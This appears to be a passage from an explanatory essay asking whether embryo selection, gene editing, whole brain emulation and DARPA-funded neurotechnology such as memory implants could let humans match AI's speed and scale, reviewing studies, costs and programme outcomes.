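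Shulman and Bostrom described how to get much larger gains by repeating the selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. A laboratory would take stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs and sperm, make new embryos and select again. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add less than 65 IQ points. Scientists have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but have not yet produced a human baby this way.

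### Editing genes

Gene editing could add helpful variants without the wait for the right combination to occur by chance. In adults, this would mean changing the DNA in brain cells. Doctors can already do something similar elsewhere in the body. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by correcting one letter of DNA in his liver cells.

Intelligence is a far harder target for gene editing. If each edit added, for illustration, a quarter of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 60 edits in a large share of the brain's neurons. Polygenic scores also don't identify exactly which variants to edit. A variant in the score is often just a marker that people tend to inherit along with the causal variant, and editing the marker would achieve nothing. This matters less for embryo selection, because an embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA.

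Benson-Tilsen is enthusiastic about genetic enhancement but has low hopes for editing adults' genes. The editing molecules are difficult to get into the brain and can damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood and are no longer active in adults. He thinks two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, is an optimistic ceiling on the gain, though no experiment supports a figure that large.

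Editing an embryo avoids the problem of timing, because the edits would be present throughout development. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. He had tried to make the babies resistant to HIV by altering a single gene, and the evidence suggested that not all of their cells carried the same edits. Changing many genes at once would create more opportunities for such mistakes.

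Benson-Tilsen favours building the desired genome in a cell in the laboratory, by editing or repeated selection, and then growing a baby from it. He argues that laboratories might be able to produce a cell whose polygenic score is ten standard deviations above average. By his reasoning, if the score predicts about a ninth of the variance in IQ, its correlation with IQ is one third, so IQ should rise by a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of score. Ten standard deviations of score would then add 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or 50 points.

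The arithmetic is right, but it extends a relationship that researchers measured in ordinary people far beyond anyone who has ever lived. Variants that each help a little in an ordinary genome might not keep adding up when thousands of them occur together. The correction for family background also applies here. If the score's real effect explains closer to 5% of the differences in intelligence, raising the score by ten standard deviations would add about 34 IQ points, which would still be an enormous gain.

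Biologists also can't yet make such a cell grow into a healthy child. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active, and without the right marks an embryo develops badly or not at all. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck. He acknowledges that the child can't consent, that this is the most politically contentious approach, and that the child would take years to grow up. He is also aiming higher than 50 points. He wants many people who are seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance, because he thinks nobody alive now can work out how to build advanced AI safely.

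### What the extra points would supply

IQ scores rank people, so someone who scores 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as someone who scores 100. An average person who gained 5 points would score higher than about 63% of the population. A gain of 15 points would put them above 84%, and a gain of 50 would give them a score that about one person in 2,300 reaches.

None of these gains would make people think much faster. People with higher IQs react slightly faster on average, but their neurons fire and carry signals within the same limits as everyone else's. Neither 5 nor 50 extra IQ points would give a person the tenfold speed-up needed to match the speed of today's language models. Working memory would probably improve, since people who score well on IQ tests also tend to hold more in mind, but by a few chunks at most. People with enhanced intelligence would still need sleep and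 would still age.

Adding neurons would require a different treatment. Benson-Tilsen describes growing over 100 million of them in a laboratory and transplanting them into the brain. This would again require surgery, and would add only about 0.1% to the brain's total.

Genetic enhancement could increase the number of highly intelligent people if enough parents used it, though it would not make copies of anyone. If a whole generation gained 15 IQ points, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 0.13% to 2.3%, about 17 times as many. Even 5 points would nearly triple the share. A society with 17 times as many exceptional scientists would presumably discover more.

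An advocate of augmentation can reply that speed and copies matter less than the quality of the thinking. Vinge's dog, however fast it thought, might never reach a human insight. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* similarly distinguishes a mind that does what people do, only faster, from one that is better at thinking in the way that people are better than chimpanzees. Extra copies are also a weak substitute for better ones when the aim is a single excellent idea. If a thousand equally able researchers each attempt a problem once, their best attempt will typically be only about twice as far above average as the best of ten, by the same statistics that limit embryo selection. Raising the quality of every attempt avoids this limit.

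This is a good reason to value even a modest gain in intelligence, but such a gain would help people match AI only if they could stay ahead in quality of thought, and AI can surpass people there too. Chess engines already choose better moves than grandmasters. Developers can also improve a program's quality and speed together, while genetic enhancement mainly improves quality. An AI that thought as well as a person with 50 extra IQ points would still be faster than that person, and its owner could run thousands of copies.

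## Could a human mind run on a computer?

Implants, drugs and genetic changes all leave a person thinking with living neurons, which cannot fire much faster than they already do. Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, would avoid this limit by running a person's mind as a program. The emulated person could move to faster chips, use more of them and make copies of themselves. An emulation could run on any computer that an AI could, so it would have no hardware disadvantage.

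This makes emulation the most important route for the claim that augmentation can match AI's hardware advantages, and emulation would also bring some of the advantages of software. Sotala suggests that an emulation could alter its simulated neurons to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic engineering. It could try thousands of changes on copies of itself and keep the ones that helped. He expects self-modification to be harder for an emulation than for an AI, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand and modify.

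However, two minds on the same hardware may perform very differently. If an emulation needed the world's largest computer to run at a tenth of normal speed, the emulated person would have AI's hardware but think more slowly than before.

### How emulation would work

A simulation only has to match a brain's behaviour, while an emulation has to reproduce the internal processes that cause it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none.

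Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out what researchers would have to do, which comes to four steps:

1. **Scan the brain.** Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Most experts at a 2007 workshop thought the images would have to show details about 5 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).
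2. **Reconstruct the wiring.** Software lines up the images, follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice and marks the synapses. People then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The finished wiring diagram is a connectome.
3. **Model the cells.** Researchers write equations for how each kind of neuron and synapse behaves, and use the scan to estimate the numbers in them.
4. **Run the simulation.** A computer updates all the neurons many times a second. It also simulates a body and surroundings, so that the emulated person has something to see, hear and touch.

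Sandberg and Bostrom argue that researchers could emulate a brain from a complete list of its parts and rules for how each responds to its neighbours, without knowing how the brain produces intelligence. Emulation would therefore avoid Horgan's objection that nobody has cracked the neural code.

Brain emulation relies on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, that below some level, finer details stop mattering. A programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing how it changes its bits, without modelling the currents in its wires. If the brain has no such level, molecular events too small to include could change what a person thinks, and emulation would be infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

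### How much computing power it would take

Sotala's range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second for a detailed simulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. For their middle estimate, 10²² operations per second, they divided the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments and assumed a thousand operations on each, ten thousand times a second.

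An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The largest AI clusters of 2026 probably have about as much computing power as a million H100s, or 10²¹ operations per second. The last column of the table shows how fast an emulation would run on such a cluster if arithmetic were the only limit.

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Speed on a cluster of 10²¹ |
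|---|---|---|---|
| Which neurons fire, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 1,000 times real time |
| Also voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | A tenth of real time |
| Also the concentrations of many chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | A ten-thousandth of real time |

Whether emulation would let people match AI's speed therefore depends heavily on how much detail it needs. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the required level of detail in this range. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to need more detail than later ones, because researchers would not yet know what they could safely leave out.

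Zanichelli and colleagues think that simulations of mammal brains are now limited mostly by memory and by the speed of the links between chips, more than by arithmetic. By their estimate, one of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips could do all the arithmetic for a mouse brain, but the model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and the chip has 0.288 terabytes. For a human brain at the lowest level of detail in the table, a thousand H100s could do the arithmetic, but it would take about 28,000 Blackwell Ultras to hold the data.

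Sandberg and Bostrom forecast when a million dollars would buy enough processing power for each level. For 10¹⁸, they gave 2019 based on supercomputer trends and 2042 based on trends in ordinary computers. The earlier date was too optimistic, since a thousand H100s still cost far more than a million dollars. For 10²², the dates were 2033 and 2068. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the middle level of detail is enough.

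### What researchers have mapped and simulated

The fruit fly is the most complex animal whose adult brain scientists have fully mapped. The FlyWire project's connectome of a female fly has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and took 33 person-years of proofreading. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, led a team that turned this map into a working model of over 127,400 neurons. The team fitted only one number to data, the strength of a single synapse, and used the same value throughout the model.

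The model's predictions agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. For example, the team could activate the simulated neurons that taste sugar and see whether the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts responded. This accuracy is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it supports the idea that wiring determines much of what a brain does.

But the model had no body, and its neurons were silent until stimulated, whereas real ones fire spontaneously. It also omitted the direct electrical connections between neurons and most effects of the chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave. Other researchers have built a detailed simulated fly that walks and flies, but an artificial neural network controls it instead of a copy of a fly's brain.

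The MICrONS project has mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before mapping it, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, so they can compare what the cells did with how they connect. By January 2025 they had proofread only about 2% of the neurons. One estimate puts the cost of proofreading a whole mouse brain at more than a billion dollars.

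Another team trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films. The network predicted how neurons in the visual cortex would respond to new videos. But it learned from the neurons' activity rather than being built on a map of their connections, so it is a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped in comparable detail is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but the first release included only 104 proofread cells, each of which took more than 3.5 hours to check. At that rate, proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million person-years.

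An AI system called PATHFINDER reportedly made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality mouse data. Even with the same improvement on human tissue, proofreading a whole brain would take nearly two million person-years, so the work would have to become almost fully automatic.

Simulations of the whole human brain already exist, but they do not copy the connections between neurons in any particular person's brain. The Digital Twin Brain ran 86 billion simplified neurons on a cluster of about 14,000 chips. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the 164 trillion estimated for the human neocortex alone. Its builders estimated the connections from brain scans with a resolution of 3 millimetres. A cube of brain that wide holds almost two million neurons on average, so the scans can't show which neuron connects to which.

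After the model was adjusted to fit brain scans, its activity correlated with the scans at 0.75 across the cortex. It also predicted fairly well how strongly people would react to emotional images. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds. Computers can therefore run a network of this size, but the model doesn't have any particular person's memories or skills.

Even a perfect map of a dead brain wouldn't show how strongly each neuron affects the others. Researchers can measure this in small animals by recording and stimulating living cells, but no one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure relates to activity in worms, fish and flies, then using that relationship to infer what a scan of a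 larger brain can't show. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

### Replacing the cortex gradually

Sotala describes a slower route that he and Harri Valpola proposed, an implant called an "exocortex" that would connect to a living brain and gradually take over the functions of the cortex. They pointed to existing research on artificial replacements for parts of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement.

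An exocortex that gradually took over the brain's work would not require a complete brain scan, and the person would stay alive and awake throughout. But it would have to exchange signals with the remaining neurons in both directions, and today's implants are worse at writing to the brain than at reading from it. It would also close the hardware gap only when very little of the person's thinking was still biological. If living neurons still handled half the steps in a train of thought, the person could think at most twice as fast, by Amdahl's law.

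### Would the emulation be the same person?

Suppose a future scanner could copy a woman's brain without harming it. Even if the emulation thought a thousand times faster than she did, her own abilities would be unchanged, so she would not have been augmented. If the scan destroyed her brain, as current methods would, emulation would augment her only if the program were a continuation of her.

Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation may be "a radical new form of human enhancement", but they do not try to settle this question. They distinguish an emulation that behaves like a particular person from one that is conscious, and both from one that is the same person. Their test for being the same person is whether it would be rational for someone to care about the emulation's future as their own. Sotala groups emulations and AI as "digital minds", which suits his comparison of both with biological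 people.

If an emulation is only a copy of a person, it does not show that people can augment themselves. It might still satisfy someone who mainly wants minds with human memories and values to keep up with AI.

Pearce thinks a program on an ordinary digital computer could not be a continuation of anyone. He conjectures that unified experience depends on quantum states in the brain. If so, copying the pattern of neural activity would leave experience out. He compares a unified mind arising in software to the population of China suddenly merging into one conscious subject. In his view, uploading would replace the person with a program that has no unified mind, however well it did their job. He acknowledges that most AI researchers disagree.

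Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the same mental state can occur in different physical systems, and they think a successful emulation would be persuasive evidence for this. Pearce also says that consciousness causes people to ask questions about it. If this is right, an accurate emulation without consciousness should behave differently from the original, perhaps by discussing experience differently. An emulation that behaved just like the original would count heavily against his view, but nobody is close to being able to run this test.

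### What emulations would do to everyone else

Hanson argues that emulations would outcompete ordinary workers because employers could copy them. In Sotala's summary, a firm could find the emulation willing to work for the lowest wage and copy it until it needed no more workers of that kind. Wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of the hardware. Emulations would be poor individually but wealthy as a group, and Hanson expects them to live in cities so dense that the rents would exclude most humans.

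Fatigue in digital workers would not protect human jobs either. Sotala cites Carl Shulman's suggestion that a firm could save a digital worker in a rested state, run a copy until it tired, then delete that copy and start a new one from the saved version.

The argument depends on emulations being cheap to run. If one needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, running it on a thousand H100s would take 700 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost $70 an hour, and few jobs pay that much. At 10²² operations per second, the electricity would cost $700,000 an hour. Hanson's scenario therefore requires much more efficient chips or much simpler models of the brain, though an emulation of an exceptional scientist might be worth the cost much sooner. Governments could also restrict copying. But if Hanson is right, emulation would let some people match AI while leaving those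 who stayed biological further behind.

### Would AI arrive first?

Sotala's comparison of computing needs suggests that AI has an advantage over brain emulations even on the same hardware. An emulation has to copy every relevant detail of a brain that evolved under biological constraints, while AI designers can use any algorithm that works. If an AI needed 10¹⁵ operations per second to match a person and an emulation needed 10¹⁸, the hardware for one emulated person could run a thousand AI workers.

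In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI as a goal because researchers could measure how far they were from it, while nobody had a clear way to tell how close AI was to success. They still listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. Since then, AI systems have come to write most of the code at some companies, while emulation researchers have completed a fly's wiring diagram and are still working on a fish's.

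Emulation could come before advanced AI if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it for decades. Otherwise, AI will probably be well ahead by the time anyone can scan a human brain. The scan may also be unusable without AI, since proofreading billions of neurons would be impractical without its help. In that case, emulation could eventually let people run on the same hardware as AI, but AI would have been using it for some time before then.

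## What have DARPA and other agencies funded, and what came of it?

Much of the research behind today's brain implants began with money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky new technology for the American military. DARPA has funded attempts to link brains to computers since 1974. Someone who expects augmentation to be easy can point to the agency's record, since it also played a key part in creating the internet and GPS.

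DARPA funds research at universities and companies instead of doing its own. Its programme managers usually come from one or the other, stay for about five years, and choose the goals and the teams. In *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a 2023 article in the biology newsletter Codon, Niko McCarty and Milan Cvitkovic counted at least 40 neurotechnology programmes in 24 years, many with budgets of $50 million to $100 million. Eight managers had run most of them. McCarty and Cvitkovic suspect that DARPA keeps funding brain research partly because managers interested in it rise to senior posts and hire others who share that interest. If so, the steady funding is only weak evidence that the research is close to success.

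### Computers as tools for thinking

ARPA first supported augmentation through computers rather than implants. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which proposed a partnership in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work. He had timed his own technical work and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time finding information and getting it into usable form. Licklider joined ARPA in 1962, and DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) traces the modern internet to the work that began under him.

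Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future, and wrote that the period of partnership before then might last ten years or five hundred.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, described a similar aim in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). With ARPA's support, his laboratory built a system that he demonstrated in 1968. It included the first computer mouse, links between documents, and a way for two people in different places to edit the same text. In October 1969 the institute received the first message sent over ARPA's new computer network.

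If tools count as augmentation, this was the most successful augmentation research that any agency has funded, since billions of people now use its descendants. But it did not specifically help people catch up with machines, because AI companies train their models on text from the internet and deliver them over the same network.

### Reading signals from the brain

In 1973 Jacques Vidal, a professor at UCLA, suggested in a speculative paper that people might control artificial limbs or even spaceships with electrical signals from the brain. The next year DARPA, formerly ARPA, started a programme called Biocybernetics to build new links between people and computers. Its results included a silent typewriter that users controlled through electrodes on their muscles. DARPA's interest then faded for about two decades.

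DARPA returned to the field in 1999 with a programme that combined biology, computing and tiny electronics. Three of the teams produced landmark results in monkeys. Miguel Nicolelis's team built a device that helped monkeys reach and grasp. Richard Andersen's team decoded where monkeys wanted a cursor to go while the animals stayed still, and John Donoghue's team showed that a handful of neurons could provide enough information to move a cursor. DARPA expanded the work in 2001, and Donoghue went on to help found BrainGate, the research programme behind Casey Harrell's speech implant. Harrell began using the implant at home every day more than two decades after the monkey experiments.

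From about 2004 the emphasis shifted to injured troops. Geoff Ling, an army neurologist, managed the Human Assisted Neural Devices (HAND) programme, which aimed to give amputees artificial limbs they could control with their brains. Codon puts its budget at $150 million or more, probably the largest of any DARPA neurotechnology programme. A related DARPA programme paid for a robotic arm that the FDA cleared for sale in 2014. This is the best example of a DARPA-funded limb reaching patients, though they control the commercial version with muscle signals and foot sensors rather than an implant.

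The table sets out the main programmes and the people they were meant for.

| Programme | Dates and known budget | Intended users | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biocybernetics | From 1974 | Able-bodied people | A silent typewriter worked by muscle signals |
| Brain Machine Interfaces and its predecessor | From 1999 | Research in animals | Monkeys moved cursors with brain activity |
| Augmented Cognition | Early 2000s | Able-bodied troops | Prototypes that adjusted to a user's workload |
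| HAND | From about 2004; at least $150 million | Amputees | Advances in brain-controlled limbs |
| REMIND | From 2009; about $15 million | People with memory loss | A memory implant that worked in rats and monkeys |
| Restoring Active Memory (RAM) | Five years from about 2015 | Troops and veterans with brain injuries | Short-term memory gains in epilepsy patients |
| Targeted Neuroplasticity Training | From 2017 | Able-bodied troops | Faster learning in small experiments |
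| Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) | From 2018; at least $125 million | Able-bodied troops | Human tests by 2023 and no announced product |

DARPA has therefore paid for both restoration and enhancement, but its best results have been in patients.

### The memory implant

The REMIND and RAM programs have come closest so far to producing an implant that improves thinking. Theodore Berger and Dong Song of the University of Southern California (USC) worked with Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler of Wake Forest, who had studied memory signals in animals for two decades. Their device acts on the hippocampus, where memory signals pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. If damage interrupts this step, a computer might be able to calculate how CA1 should respond and make it respond that way.

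When DARPA's first grant ran out, Berger had no money left for human trials. Musk, who had not yet started Neuralink, gave him a million dollars towards testing the device in people and later developing one for healthy adults. DARPA also continued to support the research. Beck (2018), in *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds*, describes the first published trial, which involved eight people with epilepsy. Surgeons had already put electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures, so the researchers could test the device without additional surgery. The trial had four stages:

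1. The patients looked at a simple image on a screen. After a short delay, they tried to pick it out from a group of four or five while the electrodes recorded activity in the hippocampus.
2. The USC team took the recordings from correct answers and built a mathematical model for each patient. Given the activity in CA3, it predicted the pattern of firing in CA1 that went with successful memory.
3. The patients did the task again, and electrodes in CA1 delivered the predicted pattern while they were looking at the image they had to remember.
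4. In a second test, the patients looked at sets of three pictures and tried to identify the ones they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier.

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, reported that stimulation improved performance by 37% on the short task and 35% on the longer one. These are relative gains, so a patient who normally got 60 of 100 answers right would get about 82 right after a 37% improvement.

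The patients served as their own controls. In *Improvement in Delayed Recognition Using a Novel Neural Prosthesis*, an early pilot with three patients, Wicks, Witcher and colleagues compared the model's pattern with random stimulation and with no stimulation. The model's pattern did better than both. This suggests that the benefit came from the particular pattern and not just from stimulating the hippocampus, which often does harm. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists at least six earlier experiments in which stimulating the hippocampus or the tissue around it made memory worse.

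Later studies with more patients found smaller gains. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) analysed results from 25 epilepsy patients, some of whom had also had head injuries. A third of the trials used a stimulation pattern expected to help, a third used a pattern not expected to help, and the rest used no stimulation. Patients without head injuries remembered 70.6% of the images without stimulation and 81.1% with the helpful pattern, a relative gain of 15%. The injured patients gained about the same. The unhelpful pattern barely affected the uninjured patients, but it lowered the scores of patients with serious head injuries from 70.6% to 60.2%.

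Even the 15% may be too high. Some patients received a newer kind of stimulation, with a separate fixed pattern for each category of image, and it consistently made them worse at remembering buildings. Roeder and colleagues left those trials out because they suspected they had defined the category badly. A gain as large as the original one appeared only among four uninjured patients who received the original kind of stimulation. Their scores rose from 66.0% to 89.7%, but much of that gain could be due to chance in such a small group.

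*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the 2018 paper, tested the newer method on 14 patients with five categories of image. Stimulation significantly changed memory performance in only 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category. Improvements outnumbered declines by nearly two to one, but almost all the improvements were in people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. The researchers acknowledged that their stimulation patterns were not accurate enough to improve memory consistently.

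These results support restoration better than enhancement. The strongest evidence for enhancement comes from the four uninjured patients, but all of them had epilepsy, and some patients in the uninjured group had impaired memory. It can also be hard to tell whose memory is normal. One 31-year-old woman appears in both studies, and the researchers rated her memory as normal in the first and mildly impaired in the second.

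All the gains are also in tasks that computers do perfectly. A phone can store every picture the patients saw and identify each one without error. To match this, an implant would have to give a person reliable recall of whatever they needed, for years. In Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Neural Prosthetic Device Can Help Humans Restore Memory* (2024), Brent Roeder describes the more modest hope that patients might remember whether they had taken their medicine or locked the door.

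### Stimulating the brain when memory lapses

Michael Kahana, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, led another part of RAM. His team tried to detect when a person was about to fail to remember something and stimulate the brain at that moment. *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this method in 25 epilepsy patients, who studied lists of 12 words, did arithmetic briefly, and then recalled as many words as they could. For each patient, the team trained a program to predict from brain activity whether the patient would remember a word. If the program put the chance of recall below 50%, electrodes delivered current for half a second.

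Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, made patients 15% more likely to recall a word. Patients in this group normally remembered about three of the 12 words, so a 15% gain on every word would add about half a word per list. Stimulating other areas produced no gain and may have made recall slightly worse. *Electrical Stimulation Modulates High γ Activity and Human Memory Performance*, a study of 22 patients that tested four brain areas, also found an improvement only from stimulating this area.

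*Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* (Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to 47 patients, including 14 from an earlier study. In 34 of them, stimulation when a program predicted a memory lapse raised recall by 10.4%. A labelling error had left the prediction programs for the other 13 no better than chance, so these patients received stimulation at effectively random moments and became an accidental control group. Their recall did not improve. This suggests that the timing matters, but the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

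The position of the electrodes seemed to matter even more. Recall rose by 28% when they were close to white matter, the long fibres that connect brain areas, but by only about 1% when they were further away. Doctors had placed the electrodes to look for seizures, so a purpose-built implant could probably do better than the average result. The review *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* is similarly hopeful and treats this research as a proof of concept for improving attention and focus.

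However, the method works by improving memory at moments when it is working poorly. Kahana told the medical journalist Jake Remaly that, based on earlier work, stimulating the brain when it was already working well would probably make memory worse. If this is true in general, an implant like this could bring a person's average closer to their best, but not raise their best. The prediction programs were also only slightly better than guessing. Given one word that a patient would remember and one they would forget, a program could tell which was which about 62% of the time.

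### Why the memory implants did not become products

Song told Codon that more than 40 epilepsy patients eventually tried the hippocampal implant. The researchers used existing equipment that the FDA had cleared for research, with temporary electrodes that doctors removed after about two weeks. A commercial version would need electrodes that could stay in the brain for years. DARPA does not pay for this stage, and Song said the agency leaves once the technology matures.

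Kernel, the company whose plan for a brain chip Hanson criticised, licensed some of the technology and tried to develop the kind of augmentation that the matching claim describes. It gave up on the implant after about a year and turned to devices that measure the brain from outside the head. Kahana's team started its own company, Nia Therapeutics, to treat memory loss.

The 2026 review *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current approaches to memory implants "largely exploratory". Another review from that year, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, says it is still unclear whether the gain in the first eight patients would hold for larger groups and other tasks.

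DARPA has also promoted a more dramatic result. At a 2015 event, Ling said that researchers had transferred a memory from one rat to another, which could then do in seconds a task that normally took eight weeks to learn. If people could acquire skills this way, they would have something like a program's ability to copy what another program has learned. But in the 2022 paper, Roeder and colleagues, including Deadwyler, say only that researchers have transferred such information between subjects "in a limited manner". The rats' task was very simple, and nobody has transferred a human skill.

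### Enhancing healthy people without surgery

DARPA's attempts to enhance able-bodied troops have mostly avoided surgery. In the early 2000s, its Augmented Cognition program used sensors to estimate a person's mental workload from brain waves, heart rate and similar signals, and a computer adjusted what it showed them accordingly. Honeywell's version for foot soldiers could hold back less urgent messages when a soldier was overloaded. This might help people use their attention better without increasing how much they have.

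Targeted Neuroplasticity Training, which began in 2017, aimed to speed up learning by stimulating nerves outside the brain, in the hope of releasing chemicals that make the brain more adaptable. In one of its experiments, published in 2020, Fernando Llanos and colleagues taught 36 English speakers to distinguish the four tones of Mandarin. Some received an electrical current at the ear that was too weak to feel. Pairing the current with the easier tones improved performance by about 13% on average, but pairing it with the harder tones didn't help. This is evidence of enhancement in healthy people, though it comes from a small study of one narrow skill.

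In 2021 the US Air Force Research Laboratory published an experiment in which 40 people stayed awake for 34 hours and half received stimulation of a nerve in the neck. The stimulated group multitasked better and felt less tired than the group that received a sham treatment. If larger trials confirm this, nerve stimulation might help people work through a night, but it would not remove the need for sleep.

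In 2014 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA, began a programme called SHARP (Strengthening Human Adaptive Reasoning and Problem-Solving) to improve reasoning in healthy, capable adults. Of all these agencies' programmes, it came closest to trying to raise general intelligence. In one SHARP trial, which Aron Barbey's group at the University of Illinois published in 2017, 318 healthy young adults spent four months in one of five groups. People who combined mental exercises with physical training, in some cases with brain stimulation as well, learned the mental exercises better than people who did only the mental exercises. This result covers only the tasks people practised, and gains from brain training are usually limited to those tasks.

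### What happened to N3

N3 was DARPA's most direct attempt to give healthy people a fast link to machines. DARPA announced the programme in *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018), and its *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) named the six teams it would fund. The teams planned to use light, ultrasound, and electric and magnetic fields to read from the brain or write to it through the skull. Four aimed to keep everything outside the body. The other two would also put something inside the brain, such as tiny particles to convert neurons' electrical signals into magnetic ones.

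Al Emondi, the programme's manager, argued that AI, drones and cyberattacks might make conflicts unfold too fast for people to manage with current technology. He wanted an interface that a commander could put on like a helmet for a mission and then take off. The aim was to help healthy people keep up with the speed of machines, which is close to the claim that augmentation can match AI's hardware advantages.

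DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* specifies a portable device that can read from and write to 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds. This is difficult because skin, bone and brain tissue scatter and weaken the signals. Even if a team had reached the target, one device would have had only a sixteenth as many channels as Harrell's implant has electrodes, though users could have combined several devices. Krishnan Thyagarajan, who led one of the teams, called the four-year schedule "aggressive" in IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*.

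DARPA had announced N3's aims and named its teams years before April 2026, when news outlets presented the programme as a newly revealed secret. Geo News claimed in *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED* that DARPA had "secretly published" a report on a system for controlling weapons by thought. The page behind the coverage is an ordinary summary of the programme's aims, with a notice that the programme is complete and that DARPA no longer maintains the page. It gives no results, and "complete" means only that the programme has ended, whether or not any of the devices worked.

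The last public progress report seems to be from July 2023, about when the programme was originally due to end. Perfil's *El plan secreto del Pentágono para conectar el cerebro de soldados* quotes Carnegie Mellon University, one of the six teams, as saying that it had reached the third and last phase and begun tests on people. A working headset would probably have led to papers, patents or a company by now, because universities led three of the six teams and usually publish their work, and a headset with the precision of an implant would be very valuable in medicine. However, no public evidence rules out a success that the military kept quiet.

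### Britain, China and health research

Newer public programmes concentrate on patients. The United States founded ARPA-H in 2022 to do for health what DARPA does for defence. Its FRONT programme aims to repair damaged cortex, for example after a stroke, by transplanting new tissue. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £69 million on more precise ways to interact with the brain. One of the teams whose funding it announced in early 2025 is testing an ultrasound device that sits beneath the skull and could help treat conditions such as depression and epilepsy.

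China has treated brain-computer interfaces as an industry to build up. In August 2025 seven government bodies published a plan for major technical advances by 2027 and internationally competitive companies by 2030. The plan covers medical implants as well as wearable devices for healthy people, including wearables that could monitor the alertness of workers in dangerous jobs. Such monitoring may prevent accidents, but it does not make workers more capable.

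American public funding has meanwhile fallen. The BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme to develop tools for studying the brain, received $680 million through the National Institutes of Health in 2023, $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025.

### Does DARPA's interest show that augmentation is easy?

DARPA's support is some evidence that serious people think augmentation is possible. The agency has backed unlikely ideas that worked, and Codon cites an estimate that half of American companies developing invasive brain interfaces have received DARPA money, directly or indirectly. But DARPA exists to fund projects that are too risky for others. A company could probably develop an easy improvement to healthy brains without DARPA's money, so the agency's involvement suggests that the work is hard.

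McCarty and Cvitkovic estimated that DARPA had given out more than a billion dollars in neurotechnology grants and that "basically none" of the projects had become a widely used technology for troops or veterans. N3 and one other neurotechnology programme were still running when they wrote, and N3 has since ended without a public product.

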